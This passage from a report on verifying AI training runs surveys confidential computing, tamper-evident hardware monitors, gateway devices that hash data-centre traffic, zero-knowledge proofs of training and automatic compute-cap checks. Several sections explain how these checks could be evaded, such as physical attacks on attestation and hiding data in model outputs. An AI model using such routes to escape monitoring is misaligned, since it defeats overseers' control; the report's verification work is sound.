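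Protection also slows training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on eight B200 accelerators with and without it. A training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 13.95 seconds without protection and 15.8 with it, an increase of 13%. The increase was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model and 24% for the 41-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format. The arithmetic ran at full speed, and all the delay came from encrypting the data that the chips exchanged. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured speed but not security.

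The slowdown could be much greater across several servers, which they did not test. Normally, a network card can copy data directly into an accelerator's memory. Confidential computing blocks this, so the data must pass through the CPU and an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per accelerator. Petrie and Aarne say a modern network card can carry up to 100 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid expect a new standard for connecting devices securely to allow direct copying again, once hardware and drivers support it.

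### Protection against the wrong person

Companies developed confidential computing mainly for customers who rent machines and don't want the cloud provider to see their data. When a regulator or rival state is the verifier, the party being checked may own the building and have months of unsupervised access to the hardware. Intel (2025) repeated in a security announcement that its protection does not cover the physical attacks researchers had recently demonstrated. SecurityWeek reports that AMD takes the same position, and that the researchers could also defeat NVIDIA's attestation because it relies on the CPU's.

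Petrie and Aarne add that researchers sometimes find serious flaws that attackers can exploit without physical access. They think attestation might still be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to keep a major attack secret. For treaties, they see it as a stopgap until better hardware is ready, and would combine it with seals, extra sensors and intelligence work.

Confidential computing can also interfere with other monitoring. Asad and Grunseid found that it disables detailed profiling of the accelerator and restricts precise timers, so that neither can leak secrets. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, it also prevented other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory, which an independent monitor might need to do.

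### The guarantee processor and the interlock

In Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) design, the verifier does not need to trust the accelerator. A small, separate guarantee processor monitors the accelerator, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The stronger version also puts the interlock, which would contain the FLOP counter, on the accelerator's data path.

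The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an accelerator, so its designers could publish the full design without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could then scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result when they disagree. Ideally, each accelerator's guarantee processor would be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell chip. That is about 0.5% of the accelerator's work, which is enough for spot checks.

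The interlock adds evidence about which chips worked together. Before a run, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates an encryption key and sends it only to the declared recipients, so a chip outside the group can't read the traffic. The devices can therefore report exactly which chips are in the cluster, which a power meter or a single chip's attestation can't show.

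The interlock has to keep up with the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 such operations a second, so the equivalent share of its computing power is

share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Data to encrypt | Speed | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the wider network | 128 GB per second | 0.5% |
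| Traffic to neighbouring accelerators | 900 GB per second | 3% |
| All traffic to the accelerator's memory | 3,000 GB per second | 11% |

These figures support placing the interlock at the edge of the accelerator or server, where there is less traffic, but they probably underestimate the lost time. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10–13% in ordinary 16-bit training with encrypted links between neighbouring accelerators, compared with the estimated 3%. Their use of a different chip may explain some of the gap, but the estimate also counts only arithmetic, not the time chips spend waiting for data.

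Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outsiders to add an interlock. It already handles traffic between servers, and data centres can replace it without redesigning the accelerator. Traffic on the faster direct links between neighbouring accelerators would bypass a modified network card, so the enclosure would have to surround the whole group, and the verifier would treat the group as a single device.

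They mention an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but give no test results for it. They think a full version compatible with leading accelerators would take a $10–100 million project. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to very roughly 40–90 person-years, not including the work of combining them into a working system.

### Four versions and their delays

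Developers and manufacturers could add these functions in four ways. In general, the versions that would take longest offer the best security.

| Version | What changes | Security | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Logging programs run in existing protected environments | Weak against an owner with physical access; cannot prevent the owner from using other software | Shortest |
| Firmware | Manufacturers sign new firmware for existing components | Harder to replace than software, but still open to physical attack and difficult for outsiders to audit | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
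| Retrofitted hardware | Technicians add a monitoring device to existing machines | Easier to audit, but also easier to separate from the accelerator | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Integrated hardware | Manufacturers build the monitor into new accelerators | Strongest, because signals can stay inside the chip | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips |

The estimate for integrated hardware is the sum of two periods. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that manufacturers would need 1–4 years to change all the leading designs. Using Epoch AI's data on NVIDIA chips, they estimate that the previous generation remains useful for frontier development for another 2.7–3.9 years after a new one launches. The total is counted from when a manufacturer begins serious work. If that happened in December 2026, older chips would stop being useful for frontier training between the second half of 2030 and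 late 2034.

The wait would be longer if production grew more slowly, because new chips would take longer to outnumber the old ones. Even then, a developer could still use the older chips for smaller runs, which matters more as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

The delay is a strong argument for starting with software, even though software is less secure. Petrie and Aarne expect that programs for checking workloads could later move to dedicated hardware if it supplied the same information. Firmware could go further than software and enforce rules by stopping any accelerator that does not regularly receive a new licence. A regulator could then make each licence depend on evidence from the logging software.

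### Should the enclosure record tampering or respond to it?

A tamper-evident enclosure shows visible signs if someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear materials. They think a basic version could be ready within one to three years, since it needs neither a battery nor a way to disable the chip. Some Cold War seals were reportedly defeated, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without leaving traces would be much harder. The main weakness is the time between inspections, when an owner willing to be caught could break the seals and start a forbidden run.

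A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh around the device, that detect a breach and immediately wipe the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign valid statements. A stronger version also permanently disables the accelerator. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the owner cuts the power. A third kind of enclosure derives the secret key from the physical properties of its own walls. Opening it destroys the key without a battery, but may not do so quickly enough to stop some attacks.

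False alarms can do more damage with a tamper-responsive enclosure than with a seal, because a faulty sensor could destroy an accelerator, whereas a broken seal leads to an inspection. States might also fear that a rival could disable their chips from a distance. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

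Companies already sell tamper-responsive modules for protecting cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four with the highest rating under the US standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But an AI accelerator is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to flow through the enclosure or carry heat across its wall. Petrie and Aarne also think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

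Repairs are another problem. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) put Meta's rate of unexpected hardware failures with Llama 3 at about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a sealed server with eight accelerators would have a failure every 260 days on average, and a sealed rack with 72 every 29 days. A restart would fix some of these failures. For the others, Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the enclosure can stay closed.

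### Monitoring the network instead of the chips

Cankaya and colleagues propose leaving the accelerators alone and watching the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. Their Secure Gateway Device records a hash of all the data that passes in either direction. It works as follows:

1. The device overwrites parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message. Where it needs random values, both sides contribute to them, so neither can choose the result.
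2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
3. A processor that the verifier supplies hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. A passive optical splitter gives the developer a copy of that transmission, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. The developer stores the original data. If the verifier later challenges some of the hashes, the developer sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether they fit the declared work.

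As in a transcript audit, the verifier can check a random sample of the records. If 0.1% of them were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

This design is attractive because it doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. Each side supplies some of the parts and uses optical splitters to monitor the other's. Cankaya and colleagues consider this important because, according to a survey they cite, no single technique can assure a party facing a capable adversary that no hidden changes were made to a chip during its design or manufacture.

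The gateway doesn't monitor activity inside the data centre, so a developer could train an undeclared model and keep it on site without the gateway recording anything about the training. Cankaya and colleagues mainly want to stop the results from leaving, and they say that detecting hidden computing would require other measurements. The gateway also doesn't cover wireless signals or other connections that inspectors have missed, or limit hidden messages coming in.

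Some information could also leave inside the model's ordinary answers. Small differences between chips mean that a verifier can't predict every answer exactly, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. For 200,000 accelerators that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be sent out in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the whole cluster is serving users and that the developer controls every answer. Deterministic software, like that used to repeat training exactly, would shrink the gap. A cluster used only for training would not produce a stream of answers to users.

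So far, the evidence for the gateway comes from a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at that speed. The complete gateway design still needs testing on real hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team.

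### Whom the verifier must trust

| Evidence | Whom the verifier must trust | What must remain secure |
|---|---|---|
| Record signed by the developer | The developer | The developer's signing key |
| Record signed by a training platform | The platform's operator | The platform's software and signing key |
| Attestation from existing chips | The makers of the accelerator and CPU, and the auditor who approves the software | Keys inside machines that the developer may own |
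| Guarantee processor | Its designers and manufacturers, or the auditors who inspect it, and whoever can update its rules | The enclosure and the supply chain |
| Secure Gateway Device | The verifier's own equipment and the inspectors who check the site for other connections | The site's isolation and the facility that checks challenged data |

A domestic regulator may find it acceptable to trust the vendor, since NVIDIA has little obvious reason to help one customer deceive the government. Trusting the vendor is harder between rival states. If China wanted to verify an American training run with today's attestation, it would have to rely on NVIDIA and on Intel or AMD, all American companies. The guarantee processor is meant to replace that trust with open designs, joint inspection, and updates that need approval from several parties.

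Those parties would also have to agree on which devices are genuine. Today, the manufacturer usually supplies the list of valid device keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each state monitoring the production of guarantee processors publish its own list, so that anyone could compare them. If a key appeared on one list but not the others, the states could reject statements from that device until inspectors had examined it.

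## Can a proof confirm the training without revealing the model?

With the methods described so far, a verifier has to see much of the developer's work or trust whoever built the monitoring equipment. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle avoid both. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments to its data and weights, along with a proof that a particular computation connects them. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary software, and checking it usually takes much less work than repeating the computation (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

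### Proving one small training step

Suppose a model has a single weight and makes a prediction by multiplying its input by that weight. The weight is 3, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 10, so the model predicts 6 and its error is −4. If the loss is half the square of the error, the gradient is the error times the input, or −8. With a step size of 1/8, the update gives

new weight = 3 − (1/8) × (−8) = 4

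The developer commits to the old weight, the input, the correct answer and the new weight without revealing them. Proof software then turns the training step into equations that the hidden numbers must satisfy:

- prediction = old weight × input
- error = prediction − correct answer
- gradient = error × input
- 8 × new weight = 8 × old weight − gradient

A proof system for this step needs three properties. Completeness means that a developer who carried out the step correctly can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. (This is different from the earlier sense of completeness, that the developer declared all relevant training.) Soundness means that a developer who committed to a new weight of 5 would have only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the verifier accepts. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the values 3, 2, 10 and 4 except that the equations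 hold.

A real training step involves trillions of such equations, so proof systems use random numbers to test many of them at once. Freivalds' algorithm, a test for matrix multiplication, is a simple example. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the developer claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector r, say (3, 5), and compares two results:

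A × (B × r) = A × (45, 61) = (167, 379)

C × r = (167, 379)

The two results match. If the developer had claimed 51 instead of 50, the second result would have been (167, 384). For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this test needs over 5,000 times fewer multiplications than recomputing the product.

Many proof systems use a more elaborate test called sumcheck, which works on hidden values. The developer makes a claim about a very large sum, and each round halves the number of terms left to check. In every round, the developer sends a polynomial and the verifier evaluates it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 4 agree at four points at most, so a false one is very unlikely to pass. The longest sumcheck in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has 23 rounds and draws its random points from about 2^255 numbers. The chance that a false claim passes is therefore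 at most 4 × 23 / 2^255, which is practically zero.

### Why training is harder to prove than a single answer

A proof that a model gave a particular answer needs to cover only the forward pass. Training adds the backward pass and the weight update. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, one for the gradient with respect to the inputs and one for the gradient with respect to the weights, so the work roughly triples. The developer has to prove this for every step, and a large run can have hundreds of thousands or millions of steps.

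The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of light fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of accelerator memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

Rounding is a more basic obstacle. Ordinary proof systems do exact arithmetic on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock, but accelerators use floating-point numbers and round constantly. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang explain in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that rounding breaks Freivalds' algorithm. The two sides of the test add numbers in different orders, so rounding can make their results differ even when the developer's matrix is correct.

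Most existing systems avoid the problem by converting the model to whole numbers and proving the converted version. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the resulting difference acceptable for a single answer. In training, however, small differences build up from step to step. The converted run would therefore end with different weights from those the chips produced, and the developer would have proved a run that did not take place.

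Another approach is to design proofs that tolerate small errors. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) gives the first efficient proofs for long chains of arithmetic in which the prover and the verifier both compute only approximately. The verifier always accepts an honest result that is very close to the exact answer and almost always rejects any result farther away than a chosen limit. The work is theoretical, and the number of digits it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain, which makes it a poor fit for accelerators that train with 16-bit numbers.

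### What proofs of training have cost

Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. *zkDL* (2023) described its method as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. A 2024 system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

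The largest models so far appear in work on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a system that proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update in this kind of training. The table's figures come from Liang and colleagues, Xia and colleagues, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), which reviews earlier systems.

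| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | A training run for logistic regression | About 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitments |
| *zkDL*, 2023 | One update of an eight-layer network | 10 million parameters | Under a second |
| Kaizen, 2024 | One training iteration of VGG-11 | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds, plus 218 for the commitments |
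| *VeriLoRA*, 2025 | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for the commitments |

The systems used different networks, hardware and proof methods, so we can't conclude from the table that *zkDL* is a thousand times better than Kaizen. The table does show that proofs can now handle much larger models. But Xia and colleagues put the time to prove a LoRA step at about 1,000 times the time to run it, and training all of a model's weights would be harder to prove.

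*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, estimates that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, a million chips would need about 1,760 years to prove the training of Llama 3.1 405B. Even if the thousandfold figure for LoRA applied to full training, the same chips would need three and a half years.

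### Proving a score instead of the training

Proofs about a finished model are much cheaper. Despite its name, which is short for "zero-knowledge proof of training", zkLLMPoT proves how a model scores on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on medical texts, and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The developer fixes the program that will calculate the score and commits to the model's weights.
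3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on these texts and proves that the committed weights produce the reported score.

The developer can't tailor the model to the test, because it commits to the weights before it sees the texts. The proof covers only a forward pass, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training took. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using a single A100. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another 138–206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer does this only once per model.

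These times are for one text of 512 tokens. If the time grew in proportion, a test with 1,000 such texts would take 11–16 hours for the smaller models. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers, and added up the results. They did not time a complete proof for a trained model, which could take longer.

Proofs of forward passes are getting faster, which should help this approach. According to Xia and colleagues, a 2024 system needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The company Attestable now reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. At that rate, 2,048 tokens would take about 39 seconds.

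A score can be good evidence of what a model has learned. Liang and colleagues cite research in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could set a limit between the two values and check whether the loss of a developer's model falls below it. A regulator could also use proofs of such scores to compare a model's performance on different groups of people, or to look for an unusually low loss on one document, which suggests that the model has memorised it.

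However, the proof does not cover how the model got its weights. A model trained on licensed books and another trained on pirated copies could get the same score. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin. So this method suits rules about what a finished model can do, while rules about data, compute or training methods need proof of the training process.

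### A plan to prove sampled steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the process for a large model by proving only a random sample of it. The idea resembles a transcript audit, but the developer repeats the sampled work itself and proves the result in zero knowledge, so the auditor never receives the weights or the data. Nobody has built the system, which would work like this:

1. **Commitments.** Before training, the developer writes a precise description of one complete training step, including the model's structure, the number formats and the order of additions. It publishes a hash that commits it to this description, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random number.
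2. **Genesis proof.** The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step, then proves that it used those items and that the result follows from the description and the starting weights.
3. **Records during training.** At every step, the developer publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate values for each layer and links them to the hashes from the previous step.
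4. **Network witness.** Taps on the cables between servers record hashes of the messages. Without them, a developer could invent a consistent set of values for a run that never took place.
5. **Selection.** After training, the auditor signs the last link in the chain of hashes, so that the developer can't change the record. It then reveals its random number, which determines the steps, layers and values to check.
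6. **Proofs of sampled steps.** The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the selected calculations on its own chips and proves that the sampled values are correct.

The genesis proof connects the published description to a program that runs on the developer's chips. It covers only one step, so the developer could switch to another program afterwards. The sampled proofs are meant to catch such a switch.

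A matrix can contain millions of values, but the developer publishes only one hash for it, the root of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the developer hashes each value, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash remains. A billion values take about 30 rounds, so the developer can prove that a particular value belongs to the tree with about 30 hashes, instead of supplying all the other values.

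The last step uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly. The program checks that each sampled value matches the published hashes and, if the value crossed the network, the taps' records. It also checks the arithmetic, including the rounding, by splitting each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits and expressing the chip's rounding rule as equations between whole numbers. One multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, so a single entry in the product of two matrices 16,384 wide takes about 1.5 million.

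This approach requires deterministic training, because the repeated values must match the original ones exactly. It keeps the model's structure secret, whereas zkLLMPoT requires the developer to disclose it. An auditor could still infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

### Where the figure of 4,605 samples comes from

The number of samples comes from a formula like the one for transcript audits. If a share f of the entries is wrong and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of missing every error is

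(1 − f)^k

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want this chance to be 10^-20 when 1% of the entries are wrong. Solving 0.99^k = 10^-20 gives

k = ln(10^20) / −ln(0.99) = 46.05 / 0.01005 ≈ 4,582

They simplify the calculation by replacing −ln(0.99) with 0.01, which gives 4,605. The few extra samples make the check slightly stronger than necessary, with a chance of about 8 × 10^-21. The result depends heavily on how many entries are wrong:

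| Wrong entries in a matrix of 33.5 million | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 × 10^-21 |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |
| A single entry | 99.99% |

These figures also assume that the auditor is checking a matrix that contains errors, but it first has to choose the right step and then the right layer. If 1% of the steps in a run are false and the auditor samples 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^1,000, or about 4.3 × 10^-5, which is small but far larger than 10^-20.

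Like a transcript audit, the method could therefore miss a violation confined to a few steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method detects violations but does not provide cryptographic certainty about the whole run.

### The estimated cost

For a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add about 2–10% to the cost of training. Most of this comes from making the training deterministic, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6–8.2% in their tests on eight H100s. Hashing the intermediate values would add an estimated 0.5–1.5%. Apart from the measured slowdown, the figures behind the total, including the speed of the proofs, are estimates for a system that has not been built.

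This figure is far lower than the 500,000-fold estimate, but it is for a different guarantee. The new design needs less computation mainly because it proves so little of the run. Its creators estimate that proving every entry in a single step would take about 100,000 times as much work as proving the sampled entries, and the auditor would select only some of the steps. Earlier systems such as VeriML also saved work by proving randomly chosen iterations, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*.

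Even a sampled proof of one full step would take 1,024 accelerators about seven hours and cost roughly $14,000. The 2–10% estimate includes about $326,000 for proofs, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget, which would pay for 10 full steps and about 10,600 smaller checks. Fully checking 1,000 steps, the number on which the 4.3 × 10^-5 figure is based, would cost about $14 million, or 14% of the budget. A thorough audit could therefore cost more than twice the 2–10% estimate.

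Hardware faults could add to the difficulty of proving a training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean roughly 300 to 3,000 errors in Llama's training. Such an error could make an honest developer fail, as in a transcript audit. A dishonest developer might also try to pass off deliberate changes as faults, and nobody has a reliable test to distinguish the two.

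### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim for a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They identify 13 open problems and consider the riskiest to be a proof of backpropagation, the backward pass that computes the gradients. They say nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with at least a million parameters. But they also cite *zkDL*, which handles networks with tens of millions of parameters, and VeriLoRA, which works with models of up to 13 billion.

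In their detailed statement of the problem, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues ask for a proof for a complete language model that reproduces the accelerator's floating-point gradients bit for bit. The earlier systems proved backpropagation for models converted to whole numbers, and VeriLoRA trained only a small set of additional weights. The general claim that nobody has proved backpropagation at this scale is therefore too broad, but nobody has demonstrated the specific version this design needs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the system if such a proof could not be built.

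Developers could also change the training to suit the proof. If they trained with 8-bit whole numbers and added them up exactly, Freivalds' algorithm would work and the proofs could take much less computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that no frontier model is trained entirely this way, and developers would be unlikely to switch if it made their models worse.

### Why the plan does not yet fit frontier models

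The initial design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out three things that are now common in frontier AI.

The design excludes mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Such a model routes each token to some of its parts during the calculation, so the developer would also have to commit to these routing choices and prove them correct. The design also excludes reinforcement learning, for which a proof would have to cover how the model generated its answers and how the program scored them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can often check whether an answer is right. Finally, the design assumes that the auditor can observe all the links between servers, which is harder when training takes place in several data centres and different organisations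 control the connections.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add these features without redesigning the system, but each brings unsolved problems. Until they are added, even a successful prototype would suit only dense models like Llama 3.1 405B. For a current model that uses mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning, the prototype could not prove its pre-training or the later stage that gives it many of its reasoning abilities.

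## How can a training rule be checked automatically?

A proof or a signed record can establish what happened in a training run, but someone still has to decide whether the run broke a rule. In an automatic rule check, a program makes that decision. The developer and the verifier agree on the program in advance, and it reads only evidence that both of them trust.

### From a sentence to a test

No program can check a treaty rule such as "No party shall train a dangerously powerful model" as it stands. The parties first have to define the terms, including where a training run begins and ends. They also have to choose a measurable quantity, set a threshold for it, agree on which inputs to trust, and decide what happens when a run fails the check. The resulting rule might be: "Add up the signed counts of all operations that could have influenced the weights, including work on earlier models.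 If the next operation would take the total above 10^26 FLOP, block it."

This version is exact, but it no longer mentions danger. Whoever chose 10^26 judged what was dangerous, and the program only applies the number. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, similarly requires limits to be in units that hardware can meter, such as FLOP, tokens or running time, while people decide elsewhere whether a system caused harm. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to their technical report, suggest combining hardware limits with human judgement. Chips would block certain especially dangerous kinds of training outright, and developers of other powerful models would have to share test results.

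Here are tests for four rules, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Policy | Test | What the program reads | If the run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training below a set size | At most 10^26 FLOP could have influenced the weights | Signed counts from all contributing chips | The chips block the next operation |
| No reinforcement learning | Every batch comes from a dataset fixed before the run, and every update uses a permitted loss | Commitments and a record of operations | The developer gets no certificate |
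| Little training on weapons material | An agreed classifier flags at most 1% of documents | A random sample of the committed dataset | The developer must filter the data again |
| Test for dangerous abilities during training | The score on an agreed test stays below a limit, every 10^25 FLOP and at the end | Hashes of the weights and the test, and a signed score | Training pauses for a review |

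### The compute cap

The compute cap is the easiest of these to automate, because the program only has to add and compare. The logs that travel with the data supply the total. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the guarantee processor block any operation that would exceed the cap, including one that merges two earlier results. Suppose a developer wants to merge two partly trained models that took 6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the models have no shared history, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the processor would block the merger. If both were trained from the same earlier model, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that shared compute is counted once, so the total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the merger can go ahead.

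The check can miss a system whose parts never exchange data during training. The 2024 report gives mixtures of experts as an example, because a chip would have no simple way to detect that the network it was training was only one expert in a larger system. That applies to models trained separately and combined later. It seems much less of a problem for mixtures of experts trained as a single network. Their chips constantly send tokens to one another's experts, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, so the logs would travel with the tokens.

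### A record of every operation

To check a rule about training methods, the program has to know which operations the chips performed and on what data, not just the total compute. Petrie and Aarne propose a compute-graph declaration, in which the developer describes the work as basic operations on blocks of memory. One entry might be "multiply block 17 by block 42 and store the result as block 43", and the next "send block 43 to chip 9". Each entry names its inputs and outputs, so the entries form a graph from the data and starting weights to the finished model. Accelerators support relatively few kinds of operation, so a library of predefined operations might be enough.

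If the developer declares the whole job in advance (a static declaration), the program can check the declaration against the rules before the chips start, then confirm that the chips follow it. A mixture-of-experts model needs a dynamic declaration, made operation by operation, because nobody knows each token's path beforehand. In that case, the program checks the growing record at intervals.

The guarantee processor can test the declarations by recomputing random parts of the results. To check one entry in the product of two matrices, it needs only one row of the first and one column of the second. If 1% of the product's entries are wrong, checking 500 random entries would reveal an error about 99.3% of the time. The interlocks can confirm transfers between chips, because they already encrypt and authenticate that traffic. If the parties trust the accelerator to follow its instructions,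 the processor can read the instructions instead of recomputing results.

The recomputation depends on accurate readings of the accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated developer might falsify those readings if they pass through other components. A badly timed check could also leave a gap, but making the chips wait for every check would slow the training.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator would produce 10 kilobytes of declarations per second, assuming ten operations a second, each described in about a kilobyte. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 gigabyte a second, or about 86 terabytes a day. Each device could easily store its own part, less than a gigabyte a day, but a rule about the whole run concerns the whole graph, and no single device could keep up with all of it for long. With a million accelerators, the graph would grow by 10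 gigabytes a second, which Petrie and Aarne say is faster than a solid-state drive can write. The devices would have to summarise their own parts and combine the summaries, perhaps whenever the run saves a checkpoint.

Ten operations a second looks low for a large language model. In Llama 3.1 405B, multiplying the data for 2,048 tokens by a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation could do that about 360 times a second, which would make the raw log 36 times as large. Compression could probably remove much of that increase, since training repeats nearly the same sequence of operations at every step.

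### The limits of analysing programs

Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure for checking programs before they run can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its results will have a given property. For example, a program might start training a model only if a search for a certain mathematical object succeeds. To predict whether it will train anything, a checker might have to solve an open problem in mathematics.

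The theorem matters if developers can submit any code they like and the checker must always give the right answer in advance. A static declaration that lists a fixed sequence of operations avoids this problem because it has no unknown branches to predict. A dynamic log also avoids it, because the log records the operations that the chips performed, whichever branch the code took. A checker can add up this finite list to find out whether the total exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

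However, a log can't show what the code will do next. The program can block an operation that would break a compute cap, because it can calculate beforehand how much compute the operation will use. But it may detect a forbidden training method only after the run has used it for a while.

Another way around the theorem is to reject any code that the checker can't analyse. Framework-based verification does this by restricting the set of commands, which might exclude loops whose length depends on the data. The framework can also require information that makes a check trivial. For example, if developers have to enter the number of layers before the framework will build a model, a rule about that number needs no further analysis.

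The framework could still miss a forbidden method that someone built out of permitted commands. It has to allow matrix multiplication, which is the main operation in nearly every training method. Very general commands would therefore bring back the original problem of working out what the code does, while narrow ones would get in the way of research.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' private description of a training step works much like a narrow framework, because their proof checker rejects any operation outside a fixed vocabulary. Developers write their code in tools such as PyTorch, so someone would have to build a converter. A bug in the converter would make an honest developer's proof fail but would not let a dishonest developer's proof pass, which is the safer kind of error. A company with a new kind of attention mechanism might have to wait for an update before using it.

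### No reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the same matrix multiplications as other training, so a program that checks for it has to look at where the training data came from. In a compute graph, training on the model's own answers would appear as a path from the weights to new text and back to the weights.

A simpler test is for the program to check only that each batch comes from a dataset the developer committed to before training. This rules out fresh answers, because the developer can't commit to them in advance.

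The result depends heavily on how the rule defines reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A developer can collect these pairs in advance, so DPO would pass the dataset test. To catch it, the program would also have to check how the run calculates its loss. A developer could also have another model write thousands of solutions before the run and keep only the correct ones. Training on these involves no reinforcement learning in the run itself, but it could teach the model some of the same skills. The rule's writers have to decide whether to allow this.

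Petrie and Aarne would start with simpler checks, such as counting chips and FLOP, which they think would take about four person-years to develop once the compute graph works. They allow at least another ten person-years to explore harder checks, including one for whether a run uses reinforcement learning.

### Limits fixed before training

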